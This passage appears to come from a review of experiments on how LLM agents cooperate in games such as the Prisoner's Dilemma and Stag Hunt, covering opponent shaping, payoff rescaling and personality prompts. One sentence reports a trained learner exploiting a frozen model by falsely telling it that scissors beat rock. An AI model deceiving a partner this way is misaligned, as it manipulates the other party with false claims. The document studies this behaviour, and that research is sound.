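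One policy therefore cooperated across many sets of values, unlike the single policy for every payoff that collapsed in Agar.io. It also needed varied partners, since pairs that trained only against their latest versions became greedy. But the values had also changed during training, so the policy's cooperation doesn't show that it could handle a kind of payoff change it had never seen.

Piche and colleagues instead changed the partner in their tests after training. In a bargaining game with messages, a new selfish learner came to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment model. A similar learner exploited a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards were also easy to exploit, as other prosocial agents are when paired with selfish partners.

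*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trained shapers and their partners in a Stag Hunt but tested them only in that same game. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers also raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. All runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the partner averaged 2.86, compared with 1 in ordinary pairs. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well here, because it shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

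### Changing the numbers and keeping the words

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models nevertheless play differently when the numbers change. Five commercial models each played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games against themselves, for a total of 10,000 games in five languages. The payoffs were penalties, such as 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. Han and colleagues multiplied these by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

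Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, often in opposite directions for different models. A softmax learner with a fixed temperature would also respond to scale, because larger payoffs make its choices less random, but this effect would push all the models towards defection as the penalties grew. The scale also affected how the models followed instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative. The size of the scale effect varied with the prompt's language too, although the Chinese and Arabic prompts were confusing because they described penalties while asking the model to maximise a reward.

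*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found more stable behaviour. Its models played a Prisoner's Dilemma after learning how similar they were to their partner. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. When cooperation gave the partner a larger benefit but the cooperator gave up the same amount, models started cooperating at lower levels of similarity. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different prompts and this one tested a much narrower range of scales. But an experimenter who changes the incentives should also try a simple rescaling, to check that the model isn't just reacting to unfamiliar numbers.

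Rearranging the payoffs is a stronger test, because it changes the game without introducing new numbers. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, provides an example with no training at all. The model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, received one of 16 personality descriptions based on the Myers-Briggs types and played 20 rounds with each partner. In the notation used here, with hunting as cooperation, the results were:

| Game | h | c | m | g | Cooperation |
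|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 52.7% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 49.0% |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 52.8% |

Hunting together is the best outcome for both players in the Stag Hunt, but cooperation was less than four points higher there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The personality description mattered far more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "feeling" types cooperated 76.4% of the time and "thinking" types 21.7%. Without personality information, the model cooperated 7.4% of the time.

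The Stag Hunt result also does not suggest that the model had worked out how to play. Hunting earns more than foraging on average when the partner hunts more than a third of the time. Against a partner that hunts 52.7% of the time, hunting earns 2.64 on average and foraging earns 2.05. Two reactive learners that started at this rate would learn to hunt together and earn 5 each per round, but the personality agents averaged 2.50. Qiu reports the test without personalities only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unclear whether the model would have hunted without them.

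Larger comparisons can hide how a model responds to payoffs. *Coopshift* (2026) tests 21 versions of models from seven open families on the same 84 game settings, including eight of the Assurance game, another name for the Stag Hunt. Its main summaries average across payoff settings, so a model that always cooperated in half of them and never in the other half could score the same as one that chose at random in all of them.

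### The missing test

Few studies change the payoffs after training a language model to cooperate. Tennant et al. and Liu et al. test trained models in new games, but neither study continues training in those games to see whether cooperation lasts.

Lowering g in Tennant and colleagues' Stag Hunt, against a partner that always makes the same choice, would separate the explanations better. If the partner always forages, a model trained on the utilitarian reward should hunt at g = 0, because the pair then earns 3 instead of 2. It should forage if g falls below −1, because hunting alone then lowers the pair's total. A model that had learned to choose the cooperative label would keep hunting, and one that merely recognised a Stag Hunt would have no reason to switch at −1. If the partner always hunts, all three models should keep hunting however far g falls.

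Researchers could then let two such models keep learning from only their own payoffs. At g = −5, the threshold rule predicts that a pair hunting 90% of the time would continue to hunt, while a pair hunting 80% of the time would learn to forage.
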